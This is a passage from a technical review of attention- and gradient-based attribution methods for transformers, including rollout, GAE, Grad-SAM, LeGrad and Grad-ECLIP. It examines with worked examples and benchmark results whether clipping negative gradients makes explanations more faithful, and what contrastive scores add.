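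### Rollout as the gradient-free starting point

An attention matrix relates every token to every other, so the simplest map uses it directly. This map, usually called raw attention, takes the class token's row in the last layer and averages it over the heads. But by the last layer, the vector at position 40, for example, combines information from patch 40 with information from other patches.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the mixing back to the input. If we ignore the MLP, and treat values as plain copies of the token vectors, a layer with a residual connection turns its input $V$ into $V+AV=(I+A)V$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Halving the sum makes each row add up to one again. Rollout multiplies these matrices from the last layer $L$ down to the first:

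$$\hat A^\ell=\tfrac12\bigl(I+\mathbb E_h A^\ell\bigr),\qquad \text{rollout}=\hat A^L\,\hat A^{L-1}\cdots\hat A^1,$$

where $\mathbb E_h$ is the average over heads. The map is the class token's row of the product. Many papers leave out the factor of one half, which changes the scale of the map but not the ranking.

For example, suppose a network has two layers. In the first layer, patch 2 attends only to patch 1, and the class token attends only to itself. In the second, the class token attends only to patch 2. Raw attention from the last layer attributes everything to patch 2. Rollout treats the class token after the second layer as half itself and half patch 2, and patch 2 after the first layer as half itself and half patch 1, so each patch gets 0.25.

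Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small transformer that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token, ranked the words by how much this changed the probability of the correct answer, and compared that ranking with the one from attention. Over 2,000 sentences, the rank correlation in the last layer averaged 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. On a DistilBERT sentiment classifier, they compared attention with input gradients instead, and both correlations were weak, at 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

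They also proposed attention flow, which treats the attention weights as capacities and calculates the maximum flow from each input token. The computation it requires grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, and later papers rarely run it on images.

Rollout describes how attention could carry information through the network. It does not depend on the output, so it gives the same map for "zebra" and "elephant" when both animals are in the picture. It also omits the values and the MLPs. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses rollout to describe propagation through attention and explicitly distinguishes this from how the token vectors actually evolve.

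### Weighting attention by its gradient

The gradient of a class's score with respect to the attention weights supplies what rollout lacks. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, introduced it in a method now known as Transformer Attribution. They replaced the attention weights with a relevance matrix $R^\ell$ from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score backwards through the network by rules meant to conserve its total. They then multiplied the relevance by the gradient, entry by entry:

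$$\bar A^\ell=I+\mathbb E_h\bigl(\nabla A^\ell\odot R^\ell\bigr)^+,\qquad C=\bar A^L\,\bar A^{L-1}\cdots\bar A^1 .$$

Here $\nabla A^\ell$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the attention weights, and $\odot$ is multiplication entry by entry. As in rollout, the map is the class token's row of $C$, reshaped into the grid of patches and enlarged to the size of the image.

On ViT-Base with ImageNet images, Transformer Attribution scored 54.16 in the negative test and 17.03 in the positive test, against 53.10 and 20.05 for rollout. It also gave different maps for different animals in the same picture. In an ablation study, Chefer and colleagues replaced the gradient with the attention weights, so the method used only relevance and attention. Both scores worsened by a little over one point, to 52.88 and 18.23.

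LRP needs custom code for every type of layer. A few months later, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, dropped it and put the attention weights themselves in its place. The result is GAE:

$$\bar A^\ell=I+\mathbb E_h\bigl((\nabla A^\ell)^+\odot A^\ell\bigr),\qquad C=\bar A^L\,\bar A^{L-1}\cdots\bar A^1 .$$

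Attention weights are never negative, so clipping the gradient gives the same result as clipping its product with the weights. GAE did slightly better than Transformer Attribution in the negative test, scoring 54.61, and slightly worse in the positive test, scoring 17.32. The GAE paper concluded that LRP was unnecessary here. GAE was also designed for models with more than one kind of attention, such as those in which text tokens attend to image tokens. For these, it keeps an extra matrix for relevance between text and image, which starts at zero and grows at each layer that mixes the two. The paper also tested GAE on DETR, an object detector in which queries attend to an encoded image, by turning the maps into segmentation masks. GAE reached an average precision of 13.1, compared with 7.2 for Transformer Attribution and 0.1 for rollout. These scores use a required overlap of 0.2 instead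 of the usual 0.5, at which all the methods did badly.

The matrix product in GAE behaves differently from the one in rollout. Let $B^\ell$ stand for the part of $\bar A^\ell$ that comes from attention. For two layers,

$$(I+B^2)(I+B^1)=I+B^1+B^2+B^2B^1 .$$

If the gradients are small, so are the entries of $B$, and the last term is nearly zero. GAE then roughly adds up the class token's rows over the layers and loses most of rollout's tracing through intermediate tokens. The balance between the terms also depends on the scale of the score. Multiplying the score by 100 multiplies each $B$ by 100 and the product $B^2B^1$ by 10,000, which can change the ranking of the patches. This matters for CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, because users can compute its similarity score with or without a scaling factor of about 100.

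Grad-SAM avoids the matrix product. Barkan and colleagues score a token by the attention it receives from all the others, weighted by the clipped gradient and averaged over everything:

$$a_j=\frac{1}{LHN}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=1}^{N}A_{ij}^{\ell h}\,\bigl(\nabla A_{ij}^{\ell h}\bigr)^+ ,$$

with $H$ heads, $N$ tokens and $A_{ij}$ as the share that token $i$ draws from token $j$. GAE reads off the class token's row, whereas Grad-SAM counts every token's attention equally. A word gets a high attribution if other words attend to it and if more of that attention would raise the score. Their reason for clipping was that many near-zero attention weights in BERT had negative gradients, whose sum swamped the few positive entries. Whether clipping helps in general is a separate question, and Cui, Fan and Chen (2026), in *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and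 Gradient*, have rerun GAE with full and with absolute gradients to examine it.

AttentionCAM transfers the Grad-CAM recipe to attention. It averages the gradient over all entries of a head's attention matrix in the last layer, which gives one weight per head, and then adds up the heads:

$$w_h=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\nabla A_{ij}^{Lh},\qquad a_j=\sum_h w_h\,A_{\mathrm{[CLS]}\,j}^{Lh} .$$

The gradient only sets each head's weight $w_h$. Within a head, the patches are still ranked by their attention weights, or in reverse order if $w_h$ is negative. *GMAR* (2025) also uses gradients to weight the heads, but does so inside rollout.

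The name "Grad-CAM" refers to two different methods in these papers. The two papers by Chefer and colleagues apply Grad-CAM to the attention heads of the last layer, and this version scored 41.52 in their negative test on ViT-Base. For a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, Bousselham and colleagues report negative-test scores of 41.53 for AttentionCAM and 43.17 for Grad-CAM on token features. The near-identical scores suggest that AttentionCAM is the method Chefer and colleagues call Grad-CAM. The gap between AttentionCAM and Grad-CAM on token features is larger in the positive test, where they scored 33.54 and 26.89. The poor results for Grad-CAM in the earlier papers are therefore little evidence of how well gradients of token features work.

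### Using the gradient alone

LeGrad drops the attention weights from the product. For each layer, Bousselham and colleagues clip the gradient of the attention weights and average it over the heads and over the queries, meaning the tokens that do the attending. They then average the layers:

$$a_j=\frac1L\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{1}{HN}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\partial s^\ell}{\partial A_{ij}^{\ell h}}\right)^+ .$$

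LeGrad computes a score $s^\ell$ for each layer $\ell$ by applying the classifier to that layer's tokens, instead of using only the final output. Finally, it removes the class token's entry, arranges the rest as a grid and rescales the values to run from 0 to 1. Except for the layer-specific score and the rescaling, the formula is Grad-SAM's without the factor $A_{ij}$.

One row of a single head's attention matrix shows how much that factor can matter. Suppose the class token's attention weights on three patches are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the gradients of the score with respect to those weights are 0, 1.0 and 1.5.

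| Quantity | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | patch 2 |
| Weight × average gradient (AttentionCAM) | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.25 | patch 2 |
| Weight × gradient (GAE, Grad-SAM) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | patch 2 |
| Gradient (LeGrad) | 0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | patch 3 |

The attention weight measures how much the class token currently takes from a patch, and the gradient measures how much the score would rise per unit of extra attention to that patch. Their product is a first-order estimate of what the patch contributes at its current weight. AttentionCAM gives patch 1 a positive attribution even though its gradient is zero, because it uses only the gradient averaged over the row.

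The right ranking depends on what we do to the patch. Suppose the row feeds directly into the score, so that the score is $0.5\times1.0+0.3\times1.5=0.95$. If we blank out a patch's value but leave the attention weights alone, the score falls by 0.50 for patch 2 and by 0.45 for patch 3, as the product predicts. If we remove the patch from the sequence, the softmax redistributes its attention among the others. Removing patch 2 lowers the score by only 0.05, because part of its attention goes to patch 3, which adds more to the score per unit of attention. Removing patch 3 lowers the score by 0.24, so in this case the gradient ranks the two patches correctly.

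The gradient alone can also be badly misleading. A patch with a weight of 0.001 and a gradient of 5 would top LeGrad's ranking for this row, although it adds only 0.005 to the score and removing it would barely change the score. Averaging over heads, queries and layers may dilute such cases, but the formula doesn't exclude them.

Bousselham and colleagues defend their choice by pointing out that some tokens in vision transformers, often in the background, are known to attract very high attention regardless of what is in the image. They found that these tokens appear as bright spots in the maps from raw attention and GAE, but mostly not in LeGrad's. Their explanation is that extra attention to such tokens hardly affects the score, so the gradient there is close to zero. Multiplying the gradient by the attention weight brings the spots back when the weight is large enough to outweigh a small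 but nonzero gradient.

Evidence from text points slightly the other way. Barkan and colleagues ran Grad-SAM on BERT with and without the attention weights, leaving everything else the same. With only the top-ranked words kept, the full method had a macro F1 of 0.921 on news articles and 0.949 on film reviews, against 0.911 and 0.946 for the clipped gradient alone. Masking the top 20% of the words also reduced accuracy a little more with the full method on all four datasets, for example by 0.195 against 0.179 on SST, a set of sentences labelled by sentiment. Using attention without gradients did much worse on the film reviews, with an F1 of 0.837. (Gradients didn't win everywhere. On the news articles, masking by the class token's attention reduced accuracy by 0.177, compared with 0.14 for Grad-SAM.)

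### How LeGrad compares with the others

The main LeGrad experiments use OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. The following results are for its ViT-B/16 model, and the removal tests are computed for the predicted class.

| | Grad-CAM | GAE | TextSpan | LeGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IoU, ImageNet outlines (high is good) | 44.50 | 47.47 | 40.26 | 58.66 |
| Average precision, same images (high) | 70.30 | 78.29 | 81.40 | 82.49 |
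| IoU, OpenImagesV7 points (high) | 8.72 | 5.87 | 9.44 | 48.38 |
| Negative test (high) | 32.01 | 47.91 | 50.92 | 50.24 |
| Positive test (low) | 36.52 | 18.66 | 15.10 | 15.06 |
| Images per second | 108 | 21 | 3.8 | 96 |

LeGrad's lead in segmentation shrinks a lot when the metric doesn't use a threshold. On ImageNet, its IoU is 11 points above GAE's and 18 above TextSpan's, but its average precision is only about 4 points and 1 point higher. The IoU scores use a fixed threshold, which penalises maps with a few very bright spots, so a good part of the lead comes from the smoothness of LeGrad's maps. The same effect may explain some of the fivefold lead on OpenImagesV7, though average precision isn't available there to check. On the larger ViT-H/14 model, LeGrad's lead over TextSpan narrowed to a factor of two (46.51 against 23.74).

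LeGrad and TextSpan scored almost the same in the removal tests, never differing by more than 0.9 points. Across four model sizes and two choices of class, TextSpan did better in seven of the eight negative tests and LeGrad in all eight positive ones. (The paper's text describes the opposite pattern.) TextSpan uses no gradients, so these tests don't show that gradients are needed for a faithful map. LeGrad produces its maps about 25 times faster.

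GAE trails LeGrad by more on OpenCLIP, but the gap is much smaller on a ViT-B/16 trained directly to classify ImageNet images. On that model, the two methods score almost the same in the negative test, where higher is better (54.68 for GAE and 54.72 for LeGrad). LeGrad is still clearly better in the positive test, where lower is better (15.20 against 17.30). For Grad-CAM, the choice of class affects the scores more than the choice of method does elsewhere in the table. Using the true class on OpenCLIP raises its negative score from 32.01 to 45.26 and lowers its positive score from 36.52 to 22.86.

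The speeds also depend on the implementation. Bousselham and colleagues measured GAE at a fifth of Grad-CAM's speed and attribute its slowness to its matrix multiplications. In *Grad-ECLIP*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) timed both methods on CLIP and found GAE only about half as fast, at 0.023 seconds per image compared with 0.011 for Grad-CAM.

None of this isolates the effect of dropping the attention weights. LeGrad also differs from GAE in how it combines layers, which tokens' attention it counts, and which score it differentiates. Its advantage could come from any of these differences.

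### Grad-ECLIP and the equivalence argument

Grad-ECLIP, which Zhao and colleagues designed for CLIP, looks at first like a token-feature method. For an image, it uses only the last attention layer. Let $v_{ic}$ be entry $c$ of patch $i$'s value and $o_c$ entry $c$ of the vector that the layer computes for the class token. The method proceeds in four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the matching score with respect to the class token's vector, which gives a weight $w_c=\partial S/\partial o_c$ for each channel.
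2. Multiply each patch's value by these weights and add up the channels.
3. Multiply the result by a spatial weight $\lambda_i$, a softened version of the attention weight.
4. Set negative results to zero.

Together, these steps give

$$a_i=\Bigl(\lambda_i\sum_c w_c\,v_{ic}\Bigr)^+ .$$

Zhao and colleagues soften the attention because CLIP's softmax puts almost all the weight on a few patches. When they used the softmax weights as $\lambda_i$, their maps looked like raw attention, so they instead use the attention scores from before the softmax, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They also merge the layer's heads into one before computing the map. The same procedure works for the words of a caption, with the end-of-sentence token in place of the class token.

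They tested the maps on the ImageNet validation set, deleting or inserting 0.5% of the pixels in each of 100 rounds. With the true class, Grad-ECLIP had an average accuracy of 0.246 during deletion, where lower is better, and 0.384 during insertion, where higher is better. GAE scored 0.336 and 0.361, and Grad-CAM 0.342 and 0.268. Setting every spatial weight to 1 changed Grad-ECLIP's results only slightly, to 0.254 and 0.372, so most of its performance comes from the method's first two steps. The brightest pixel in Grad-ECLIP's maps lay on the object in 89% of images, compared with 47% for GAE.

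In one study, 34 people guessed which of two captions CLIP would prefer. Their accuracy was 67.6% without Grad-ECLIP maps and 80.0% with them. But everyone did the part without maps first, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

Cui and Fan (2026), in *Debunking Grad-ECLIP*, showed that the first two steps compute something familiar. The class token's vector is the average of the values, weighted by attention, so $o_c=\sum_i A_i v_{ic}$. Raising $A_i$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ adds $\varepsilon v_{ic}$ to every channel. By the chain rule,

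$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial A_i}=\sum_c\frac{\partial S}{\partial o_c}\,v_{ic}=\sum_c w_c\,v_{ic} .$$

The left side is the gradient of the attention weight, and the right side is what Grad-ECLIP calculates from the values. Cui and Fan also computed both versions on 1,000 images and 1,000 captions and got the same results, apart from small numerical differences.

The equation shows how the methods are related. Without its spatial weight $\lambda_i$, Grad-ECLIP is the clipped gradient of the last layer's attention weights, which is LeGrad's signal for one layer and one query. If $\lambda_i were the softmax weight, Grad-ECLIP would be the product of attention and gradient that GAE uses in each layer. The two-token head is a simple case of the same identity, where the weights times their gradients equaled the values times their gradients.

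The equivalence holds only for the path through the values of one attention layer. The token features that Grad-CAM and AttCAT use also affect the score through the queries, the keys and the residual connection, so their gradients don't reduce to those of the attention weights. The equivalence holds even without merging the heads, because each head's gradient covers its own channels and adding up the heads gives the same sum. But setting each head's negative values to zero before adding, as GAE and LeGrad do, breaks the equality. For example, if a patch has gradients of 1 and −1 in two heads, they add up to 0 without clipping and 1 with it.

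Cui and Fan's more serious objection is that merging the heads changes the model, so the map explains the altered model instead of the original. They ran CLIP with and without the merged layer on two images and their captions. Without it, the correct pairs scored 29.10 and 35.06, and the swapped pairs scored 16.26 and 14.11. With it, the correct pairs scored 17.55 and 17.50, and the swapped pairs scored 22.53 and 15.71, so a wrong pair had the highest score.

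Zhao and colleagues preferred the single head because maps from the original heads also highlighted the object's surroundings. Using a single head makes the maps more plausible, but less faithful if CLIP does use the surroundings. Still, the maps scored well on the deletion and insertion tests. If Zhao and colleagues ran those tests on the original CLIP, as their description suggests, the altered model's pixel ranking must carry over to the original reasonably well.

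A smaller problem is that the spatial weight, as Cui and Fan describe it, compares queries and keys after scaling them to unit length, which can reverse the order of two patches. For the query $(1,0)$ and the keys $(0.8,0.6)$ and $(1.414,1.414)$, the unscaled dot products are 0.8 and 1.414, so the second patch gets more attention. After scaling, they are 0.8 and 0.707, so the first patch ranks higher.

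Cui and Fan conclude that a map should multiply the gradient by the unmodified attention weights. They argue that attention shows where the model currently attends and the gradient shows where it should attend to raise the score, so a map that relies on the gradient can look good even when the model performs badly. To support this, they froze everything in the altered CLIP except the last layer's attention weights and changed those step by step to raise the score. The maps made by multiplying the two improved along with the score. But they judged the improvement by eye, and they assume that a model with a low score should have a poor-looking map. A model can attend to the right patches and still give a low score, in which case a faithful map would look good.

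## Does discarding negative gradients make explanations more faithful?

Transformer Attribution, GAE, Grad-SAM and LeGrad all clip negative values, either in the gradients of the attention weights or in products computed from them. This practice began with little evidence. Transformer Attribution kept only positive values by analogy with LRP rules that pass on only positive relevance. Its ablation study removed the gradient and the rollout step, but not the clipping. GAE simply followed Transformer Attribution.

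Clipping negative gradients is still the default. *GLIMPSE* (2025) does it for vision-language models, and *GRAF-VLA* (2026) for models that produce actions from images and instructions. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) describes the negative gradients it removes as noise.

### Clipping before or after the sum

A patch has a separate gradient for every head and for every token that attends to it, so a method has to combine them. It can clip each gradient and then add them, add them first and clip the total, add them without clipping, or add their absolute values.

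Suppose a layer has two heads, and in both heads the class token gives tokens A and B an attention weight of 0.1 each. Token A has gradients of +3 and −4 in the two heads, and token B has +1 and 0.

| Rule | Token A | Token B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip, then add | 3 | 1 | A |
| Add, then clip | 0 | 1 | B |
| Add without clipping | −1 | 1 | B |
| Add absolute values | 7 | 1 | A |

Multiplying by the attention weights, as GAE does, scales every number by 0.1 and leaves the rankings alone.

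Bousselham and colleagues justify LeGrad with a first-order Taylor expansion of the score in the attention weights. Positive gradients are natural candidates for attribution, they argue, because more attention there would raise the score. But negative gradients count just as much in the same expansion. Removing token $j$ takes each of its attention weights $A_{ij}^h$ to zero, so the expansion predicts a change of

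$$\Delta S\approx-\sum_h\sum_i A_{ij}^h\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial A_{ij}^h}.$$

For token A, this is $-(0.1\times3-0.1\times4)=+0.1$, so removing it would raise the score by 0.1, whereas removing token B would lower it by 0.1. To first order, clipping before the sum ranks the wrong token first, so it needs a different justification.

The expansion also ignores that the softmax redistributes a removed token's attention to the others. Suppose two tokens share a query's attention equally and have gradients of −1 and −3, so they contribute −2 to the score. If we remove the first token from the sequence, all the attention moves to the second and the contribution falls to −3. If we remove the second instead, the contribution rises to −1. The first token therefore supports the score and the second hurts it, but clipping gives both zero. When a removal test actually drops tokens, the direction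 of a token's effect depends on whether its gradient is above or below the average for its row, rather than zero.

### The cancellation argument

Barkan and colleagues gave the most specific reason for clipping, which is that the negative gradients of many near-zero attention weights add up and cancel the few useful positive entries. BERT-base has 144 heads, so for a 100-token text, Grad-SAM sums 14,400 entries for each word.

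This argument depends on two premises. The first is that entries with near-zero attention weights can distort the total that much. For example, a word might have 20 entries with a weight of 0.5 and a gradient of +2, and 5,000 entries with a weight of 0.001 and a gradient of −0.1. The gradients alone add up to $40-500=-460$, so the negative entries outweigh the positive ones. Multiplied by the attention weights, the entries add up to $20-0.5=19.5$. The multiplication already shrinks the negative entries' contribution, which is what clipping is supposed to do. If the argument is right, clipping should help a lot when the map uses only the gradient and much less when it uses attention times gradient.

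The second premise is that the negative sum varies between words for reasons unrelated to their importance. If the sum were the same for every word, discarding it would not change the ranking, and if it were larger for words that lower the score, discarding it would remove useful information.

We can check the first premise using Barkan and colleagues' 2021 ablation study. They fine-tuned BERT on four tasks: sentence sentiment (SST), news topics (AG News), film review sentiment (IMDB) and true-or-false answers about a passage (MultiRC). The table shows how much accuracy drops after masking the top 20% of the words. A larger drop is better.

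| Map | SST | AG News | IMDB | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.072 | 0.109 | 0.031 | 0.113 |
| Clipped gradient | 0.179 | 0.132 | 0.059 | 0.120 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.152 | 0.120 | 0.052 | 0.103 |
| Attention × clipped gradient (Grad-SAM) | 0.195 | 0.140 | 0.065 | 0.122 |

Clipping helped in all eight comparisons. On SST, it added 0.107 to the gradient alone and only 0.043 to the product, which is largely consistent with the argument. AG News and IMDB show the same pattern, though it is weaker on AG News. On MultiRC, however, clipping helped the product more than the gradient alone.

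The opposite test, which keeps only the top-ranked words, fits the argument less well. On the film reviews, clipping raised the F1 score of the gradient alone from 0.715 to 0.946, and that of the product almost as much, from 0.743 to 0.949. On AG News, the gains were 0.119 for the gradient and 0.143 for the product. Multiplying by attention weights close to zero should have removed most of the problem before clipping. Either some of the harmful entries must have had a fair amount of attention, or there were so many small ones that they added up. So clipping worked on BERT, but probably not only for the reason given.

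The timing of the clipping also mattered. Clipping after the sum changes only words with negative totals and keeps the order of the others. If at least a fifth of the words have positive totals, it selects the same top 20% as no clipping, so we can use the table's unclipped rows to estimate how well clipping after the sum would have done.

This evidence is still limited, since it comes from one model and one cut-off per test. In the AG News removal test, the class token's attention beat Grad-SAM without using any gradients.

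A reimplementation of the method could go wrong on the three tasks that have two classes, because Barkan and colleagues describe the score for these tasks as a single logit. If a high logit means a positive review, the words that make a review negative lower the logit and have negative gradients. Clipping those gradients would discard the evidence for a negative prediction. The high F1 score on film reviews suggests that they flipped the sign for negative reviews or did something equivalent.

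### Letting the negative gradients back in

For vision transformers, the cleanest experiment on clipping alone comes from the supplement to LeGrad. Bousselham and colleagues replaced the ReLU with a LeakyReLU, which keeps positive gradients and multiplies negative ones by a slope $c$:

$$f_c(g)=\begin{cases}g & \text{if } g>0\\ c\,g & \text{if } g\le 0.\end{cases}$$

A slope of 0 is ordinary clipping, and a slope of 1 keeps the full gradient. The results match those for ViT-L/14 in the other ablation study, which computed the maps for the true class.

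| Slope | 0 (clipped) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 (full gradient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative test (high is good) | 54.48 | 54.33 | 53.25 | 52.96 | 52.01 |
| Positive test (low is good) | 15.23 | 15.39 | 15.84 | 16.33 | 16.80 |

Results on both tests get worse at every step as more of the negative signal is restored. In total, the negative test falls by about 2.5 points and the positive test rises by about 1.6. This steady trend over five settings is better evidence than a single comparison, because the settings would be unlikely to fall in the same order on both tests by chance.

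However, the sweep stops at a slope of 0 and leaves out negative slopes down to −1, where the formula gives the absolute value of the gradient. Both tests are still improving as the slope falls from 0.1 to 0, so the sweep doesn't show whether 0 is the best setting or a negative slope would do better.

LeGrad is also the kind of method that should benefit most from clipping, because it gives full weight to entries with almost no attention. The gain would probably be smaller for GAE, which weights entries by attention, but the sweep doesn't cover GAE.

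Bousselham and colleagues also justify clipping on the grounds that background tokens with high attention have near-zero gradients. This doesn't support clipping, because a near-zero gradient adds almost nothing whether or not it is clipped.

Clipping negative gradients also improved the maps' overlap with object outlines when Bousselham and colleagues tested DEX-AR, but this is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness. One result from *GETAM* (2021) suggests that negative gradients can help locate an object if a method ignores their sign. *GETAM* multiplies attention by the squared gradient, and its maps scored 2.6 points higher on segmentation of PASCAL VOC images than maps made by multiplying attention by the signed gradient. Squaring makes a large negative gradient count as much as a large positive one, which should have lowered the score if negative gradients were only noise.

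### Whether the sign is informative

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, directly tested whether the sign of an attribution is correct. For each input, they removed the token with the largest attribution in absolute value and measured the model's confidence in its original prediction. Confidence should fall if the attribution is positive and rise if it is negative, and anything else counts as a violation. They averaged over three ways of removing a token: deleting it, blocking attention to it, and replacing it with a mask token or, for image regions, a vector of zeros.

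| Map | Yelp reviews | AG News | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| Attention × absolute gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |

Taking the absolute value increased violations on all three datasets, so the sign carried information about the token's effect here. But the models for Yelp and AG News were LSTMs and convolutional networks with an attention layer on top, not transformers. In such shallow models, the path from the attention weights to the output is short, so a gradient is more likely to predict the effect of removing a token.

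When Liu and colleagues made their text models deeper by adding nonlinear layers, violations increased for almost every method. On two transformers that answer questions about images, attention times the signed gradient of the last layer had 28.7% violations on average, compared with 46.8% for a random map. GAE had only 21.2%, although its published form sets negative values to zero and so never gives a negative attribution. GAE also identified more influential tokens. Removing its top-ranked tokens, from 5% to 50% of the input, lowered the model's confidence by an average of 0.318, compared with 0.127 for the signed-gradient map.

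GAE's lead can't be attributed to clipping, because GAE also uses every layer. The lead does mean that an explanation without signs can pass a test of signs, provided that its top token really supports the prediction. The test covers only that token, so it doesn't measure the effect of clipping further down the ranking, where tokens that count against the prediction become indistinguishable from irrelevant ones.

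### Full, positive and absolute gradients in GAE

Cui and colleagues make the main case against clipping negative gradients. They think a map should approximate the model's computation as closely as possible, and that clipping makes the approximation worse. They reran GAE on ViT with the full gradient and with the absolute gradient, leaving the rest of the method unchanged.

The full gradient worked well on images with two kinds of animal. It gave positive attributions to the target animal and negative ones to the other, while ordinary GAE often gave both some positive attribution. The full-gradient maps also had less background speckle. On images with only one class, such as a snail, the full gradient failed to cover the animal. The absolute gradient covered it, but when an image contained other animals, it highlighted them too, regardless of which class the map was meant to explain.

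Cui and colleagues judged nearly all of this by eye, from a few images. Their one quantitative test compares the full gradient with ordinary GAE on 5,000 ImageNet images, each joined to a picture of a zebra. The two methods were very similar in the positive test on both ViT-Base and ViT-Large, but the full gradient was clearly better in the negative test. The full gradient gives the zebra negative attributions, so the negative test hides the zebra first, and accuracy on the original class initially rises.

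That is a real advantage, because a clipped map tends to give harmful and irrelevant patches similarly low values and so can't reliably put the harmful ones first. But the test pastes a zebra next to every object, which is when this advantage matters most, so it is weak evidence about ordinary ImageNet photographs. On those, Cui and colleagues' own examples favour clipping, and including negative gradients worsened the negative-test results in the LeGrad sweep. Cui and colleagues report no removal test for the absolute gradient.

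Their explanation for the failure on single-class images is also doubtful. They argue that, with no second object in the picture, the other 999 classes jointly pull the gradient in a hard-to-interpret direction. But the gradient of the snail logit doesn't depend on the other logits, so deleting the other 999 outputs from the trained classifier would leave it unchanged. Adding a zebra does change the map, because it changes the input and therefore every attention weight in the network.

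GAE's matrix product is another possible cause. Suppose the class token attends to patch 2 in the second layer, and patch 2 attends to patch 1 in the first. If attention times gradient is −1 for both links, the product adds $(-1)\times(-1)=+1$ to patch 1's relevance for this path, even though more attention on either link would lower the score. Each gradient is already a derivative of the final score, so multiplying them counts the sign twice. Clipping avoids the error by setting both links to zero. Methods that add up their layers, such as Grad-SAM and LeGrad, don't have this problem. How much it matters in practice depends on the size of the products, which Cui and colleagues don't measure.

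Keeping only positive values through a long chain of multiplications can also make the maps for different classes look the same. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) studied an LRP rule that passes back only positive contributions, and showed that a product of many non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank one. Such a matrix turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector, so the map no longer depends on the class it starts from. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) groups this rule with guided backpropagation and other methods that filter out negative terms during the backward pass. GAE clips after computing the gradients, and the class affects every matrix in its product, so its maps can still differ between classes. The identity matrix that GAE adds in each layer should also slow the convergence to rank one.

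### Contrastive scores

As a remedy, Cui and colleagues propose changing the score. They differentiate a comparison such as $\ell_1-\ell_2$, where $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are the logits of two classes, to explain why the model favours the first class over the second. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) had earlier put the question as "Why P, rather than Q?"

Differentiation is linear, so the gradient of the difference between two logits is the difference between their gradients. If a snail's shell, head and shell opening have gradients of 3, 2 and 1 for the "snail" logit and 3, 0 and 2 for "conch", the contrastive gradients are 0, 2 and −1. The map for "snail" alone ranks the shell first, but the contrastive map drops it because it supports both classes equally. The head favours "snail". The opening's negative value means that it favours "conch", whereas a negative gradient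 for a single logit often has no clear meaning.

Cui and colleagues used this to examine a photograph of a bald eagle that ImageNet labels as a kite. Their contrastive map showed the white head, the bird's most recognisable feature, as evidence for "kite". They then looked through the training images and found that the kite category contained many bald eagles. This is only one case, but the contrastive map led them to a checkable fact about the data, and a map that merely covered the bird would not have.

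They treat different forms of the comparison as interchangeable, as long as the score lowers one logit and raises the other when minimised. The form that they use for these maps is $(\ell_1-\ell_2)/\ell_1$, whose gradient is

$$\frac{1}{\ell_1}\left(\frac{\ell_2}{\ell_1}\nabla\ell_1-\nabla\ell_2\right).$$

If the logits are almost equal, this gradient is proportional to the gradient of the plain difference. If the logits are 10 and 2, the first class gets a fifth of the weight of the second, and the map mostly shows what counts against the second class. A negative $\ell_1$ can also reverse the sign of the whole map, but the plain difference avoids both problems.

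A contrastive score can also be combined with clipping. The clipped map for $\ell_1-\ell_2$ shows the evidence for the first class, and the one for $\ell_2-\ell_1$ shows the evidence for the second. For a method that only sums its terms, such as Grad-SAM, subtracting one map from the other gives back the unclipped map. Computing both maps therefore keeps the negative evidence without letting it cancel the positive evidence before the subtraction.

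Another way to bring in the rivals is to differentiate the class's probability, which compares it with all the other classes at once:

$$\nabla p_t=p_t(1-p_t)\Bigl(\nabla\ell_t-\sum_{s\ne t}\alpha_s\nabla\ell_s\Bigr),$$

where $\alpha_s$ is the share of the remaining probability that goes to class $s$. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, reproduced a method by Wang and Wang that builds on this equation. They used Grad-CAM without its ReLU on a convolutional network that identifies birds, and chose photographs for which the second most likely species had a probability above 0.1. They then kept only the regions with positive attributions for that species and blurred the rest. Relative to the top species, its probability rose from 0.288 to 0.461 when the score was the logit, and to 0.759 when the score was the probability. (The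 test measures probability, so it favours the map that differentiates probability, as Eriksson and colleagues point out.)

Explaining the probability no longer had an advantage over explaining the logit when one species dominated. Keeping only the regions with positive attributions for the top species gave that species a relative probability of 0.981 when the logit was explained and 0.979 when the probability was. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that this is because the many unlikely rivals largely cancel each other out in the sum. Most single-class photographs probably also have one dominant class, so explaining the probability is unlikely to help the full gradient there, and the user has to name a particular rival, as Cui and colleagues do.

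For ViT, the evidence on contrastive scores again comes mostly from visual comparison of maps. Eriksson and colleagues removed every ReLU from a gradient-weighted version of rollout and applied the result to photographs of food. The contrastive maps separated pad thai from rice more finely than the ordinary maps when the two classes had similar probabilities, and looked about the same when one class was much more probable.

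## Which layers should supply the gradients and the token features?

"This method uses all layers" is an ambiguous description, because it merges three separate choices:

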